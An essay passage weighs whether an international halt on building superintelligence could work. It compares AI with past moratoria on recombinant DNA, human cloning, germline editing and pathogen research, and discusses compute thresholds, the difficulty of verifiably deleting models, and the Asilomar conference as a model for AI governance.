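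The available alternatives to superintelligence mildly favour a halt. In Shapira's recorded debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Tegmark defended the superintelligence statement and argued that companies could pursue most of the benefits by building controllable tools, such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly proposes a moratorium that would allow narrow AI for biology and medicine, and would permit more activities as researchers came to understand AI better. Embryo testing and sperm washing were similar alternatives in the debate over gene editing. But safer tools are no substitute for superintelligence if a government wants a decisive lead over its rivals.

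### No visible line, and a moving threshold

Superintelligence has no visible line that a ban could forbid crossing, which counts against a halt. In reproductive medicine, the line is the transfer of an embryo to a uterus, and it doesn't move when techniques change. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Cellular reprogramming and bans on reproductive cloning* describes a proposal to use this line because existing cloning laws could not keep up with new methods. The proposed law would forbid implanting an embryo that is nearly identical genetically to an existing or earlier person, however it was made.

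AI development has no comparable event. Ball imagined a ban that allowed GPT-6 but forbade GPT-7 because officials had decided it was "too scary". He also thought any legal definition of superintelligence would cover systems people would want, such as one that had largely solved mathematics. Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. Instead, companies would have to convince independent experts that a system's harms were acceptably small, as drug companies do. This largely avoids the problem of defining superintelligence, but it replaces the scientific consensus that the statement calls for with a regulator's approval.

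Governments could draw the line at an amount of computing power, as the MIRI researchers propose. That line is visible, but like the older cloning laws it depends on current methods. They used an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, but Barnett cites estimates that it falls by as much as a factor of 60. At that rate, a system that takes 10,000 chips to train today would need only three of them in two years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that much better methods probably exist, because today's AI needs far more data than a person does to learn.

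The speed of change is therefore a strong argument against a long halt. It also weakens the favourable features, since developers are few and training runs are detectable mainly because training is expensive, and better algorithms lower that cost. In the recombinant DNA case, the passage of time helped regulators, because each year of harmless experiments made the danger look smaller. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that algorithms would improve much more slowly during a long pause, because money and talented people would move to other industries. That is plausible if the halt is worldwide and investors expect it to last. Investors and talented people would have little reason to leave if the pause were short or expected to end soon.

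Commercial and military interests also make superintelligence harder to ban. No industry was waiting to sell human clones, but AI companies have invested heavily in more capable systems, and Barnett expects them to lobby against restraint. States have sometimes given up weapons despite their military value. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. He also lists features that helped states give up other technologies, including a long development period with no profitable products along the way, control by a single institution, and public dislike. He found these absent or weaker in AI. American polls suggest that public dislike has since grown, but companies can still sell the systems they build on the way to superintelligence.

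### One breach and what follows

Superintelligence would also be much harder to reverse than most of the biological work. After the San Francisco researchers broke the recombinant DNA rules in 1977, they destroyed the bacteria. An AI model is a set of files, and developers routinely save many copies during training. Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem", because a developer who had deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival state. A model that took 10,000 chips to train may run on a single small cluster, so once it existed, governments would have to monitor far more machines.

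Irreversibility strengthens the case for a ban but makes a ban harder to rely on. Grace illustrates this with organisms that escape from laboratories about once a month. If the organisms caused only stomach aches, precautions that halved the chance of an outbreak would halve the harm. If the first escape would destroy civilisation, the same precautions would delay the disaster by about a month. The norm against heritable editing could survive He Jiankui's breach because the harm was confined to a few people, but a breach of a ban on superintelligence might leave no chance to restore the ban.

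Superintelligence also seems to compare poorly on whether the necessary research could continue during a halt, though this is less clear. Biologists could study edited embryos without starting a pregnancy, and they can test single mirror molecules without making an organism. Ball argued that nobody can learn whether superintelligence is safe by speculating, so researchers would have to build at least large parts of it in a restricted setting. He feared that whichever group was allowed to do this would gain a dangerous monopoly. *AI pause will likely backfire* adds that a pause would harm safety research by confining it to older models.

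These objections are serious but not conclusive. Barnett would let people keep using existing models, and researchers still have much to learn from them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* would let work expand in stages until there was "justified confidence" that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. This approach resembles Asilomar's graded rules, but it works only if each stage helps researchers understand the next.

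### The argument over Asilomar as a model for AI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may voluntarily accept prohibitions on research. The scientists there did accept prohibitions, but only on a few experiments, and in return they could do nearly all the other research they wanted. The proposed ban on superintelligence would forbid the main goal of several companies.

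*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses Asilomar to argue that careful controls need not hold science back, citing decades of research without a documented public health incident. That record is poor evidence for the controls if, as Grace concludes, there was hardly any danger to prevent. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* also concludes that oversight and innovation are compatible and prefers "speed bumps" to a complete pause. It acknowledges as an important difference that the biologists of 1975 mostly worked at universities, while most AI developers work for private companies.

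Tegmark prefers a comparison with dangerous viruses. He calls attempts to build self-improving AI "digital gain-of-function research" and asks why the biological kind should have rules when the digital kind has no binding ones. Ball replies that biology has physical checkpoints, such as secure laboratories and companies that make DNA to order, whereas "bits" are very hard to regulate. He would rather put safeguards at those checkpoints. They would help against someone who used AI to design a virus, but not against an AI system that did its damage entirely through computers.

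In a more systematic comparison in 2015, Grace judged that recombinant DNA resembled AI in several ways that make a risk hard to manage, since the dangers were new and complicated and nobody could safely learn about them by trial and error. She also found two important differences. Eminent biologists led the effort in the 1970s, while AI researchers rarely led work on AI risk. Asilomar also dealt with experiments that scientists were ready to do, not with dangers fifteen or more years away. Both differences have narrowed, as Hinton and Bengio signed the 2025 statement and some developers now talk of superintelligence within a few years.

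Blue and Hogan (2024) are more hostile in *Getting democracy wrong*, and object less to the comparison than to the model itself. They wrote before the superintelligence statement, about the Future of Life Institute's 2017 meeting at Asilomar and the 23 AI principles it produced. In their view, the institute used the prestige of the original conference to promote longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people in the distant future, and drew attention away from people whom AI already harms. They also complain that the public had no say in the agenda, and that wealthy people with a financial interest in AI were in effect writing the terms of their own regulation.

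Blue and Hogan can find support in a reunion held at Asilomar in 2000. Many of the organisers of the 1975 conference attended, and the participants agreed that the original model was no longer appropriate. Opinions on biotechnology had become too polarised for consensus, and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. Berg warned in 2008 that once corporate scientists begin to dominate research, "it will simply be too late".

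This criticism fits the 2017 principles better than the 2025 statement, which calls for a prohibition rather than self-regulation and makes public support a condition for lifting it. But the public could still only accept or refuse a technology that others had chosen to pursue, whereas Blue and Hogan want people to have a say in the purposes of AI research. Berg's warning is also relevant to the statement's scientific condition. Counting company researchers towards the consensus would mean that many of the judges had a financial interest in the verdict, but excluding them would leave out many of the people who know the systems best.

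Distrust of the model has also grown among people who study biotechnology. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking responsibility*, published for the fiftieth anniversary, grants that scientific self-government may win public acquiescence for a while, but concludes that it has "engendered reactive distrust". The subjects discussed at the 2025 anniversary meeting included the combination of AI and synthetic biology. The meeting produced no single formal output, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Its agenda was much wider than the one in 1975, which may be enough to explain the lack of a single output.

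### Few moratoria and little demand

All these comparisons rest on a small and unusual sample. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists human cloning and germline editing among technologies that people have halted, alongside biological weapons and nuclear power, and suggests that governments might slow AI too. But a halt is weak evidence of restraint if hardly anyone wanted to go ahead. When President Clinton announced his moratorium on human cloning, MIT Technology Review's *Good-bye Dolly,…* said it "stops nothing", because nobody was known to be doing such research. The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action* concedes that cloning children is not part of "any respectable research agenda". Sandberg also thinks the cloning bans succeeded simply because demand was very low.

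Throughout the table, the halts that stopped capable people from doing something they badly wanted to do all ended fairly soon. The recombinant DNA and Cambridge pauses took about seven months, the influenza pause a year, and the American funding pause about three years. Britain's ban on mitochondrial donation was much older, but Parliament lifted it a little over four years after researchers asked. The halts that have lasted, on cloning, heritable editing and mirror bacteria, concern things that few people both wanted to do and could do. Superintelligence belongs with the first group, because its developers are able and eager. The US government's 2026 refusal to fund certain pathogen research might become an exception, since it stops work that researchers want to do and has no condition for ending, but it is too recent to tell.

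In the other direction, Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint has worked, because historians notice the dangerous weapons that states built and overlook the ones they didn't. Few people remember, for instance, that the physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and that nobody built it. Observers may also assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology could never have worked. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* gives a civilian example in which demand was not obviously low. American regulators made new nuclear plants uneconomic for decades, without a police state or an economic collapse.

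Nuclear power is a useful corrective to the biological cases, but it shows how rising costs can stifle an industry, not how anyone can judge when to lift a ban. Coal and gas were also ready substitutes for it. Any list of successful halts also leaves out calls for restraint that people ignored. The Future of Life Institute's own 2023 letter, which asked AI laboratories to pause for just six months, was one of these calls, and it is closer to the superintelligence statement than any of the biological precedents. According to Harvard International Review, development seemed to speed up instead, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, started an AI company.
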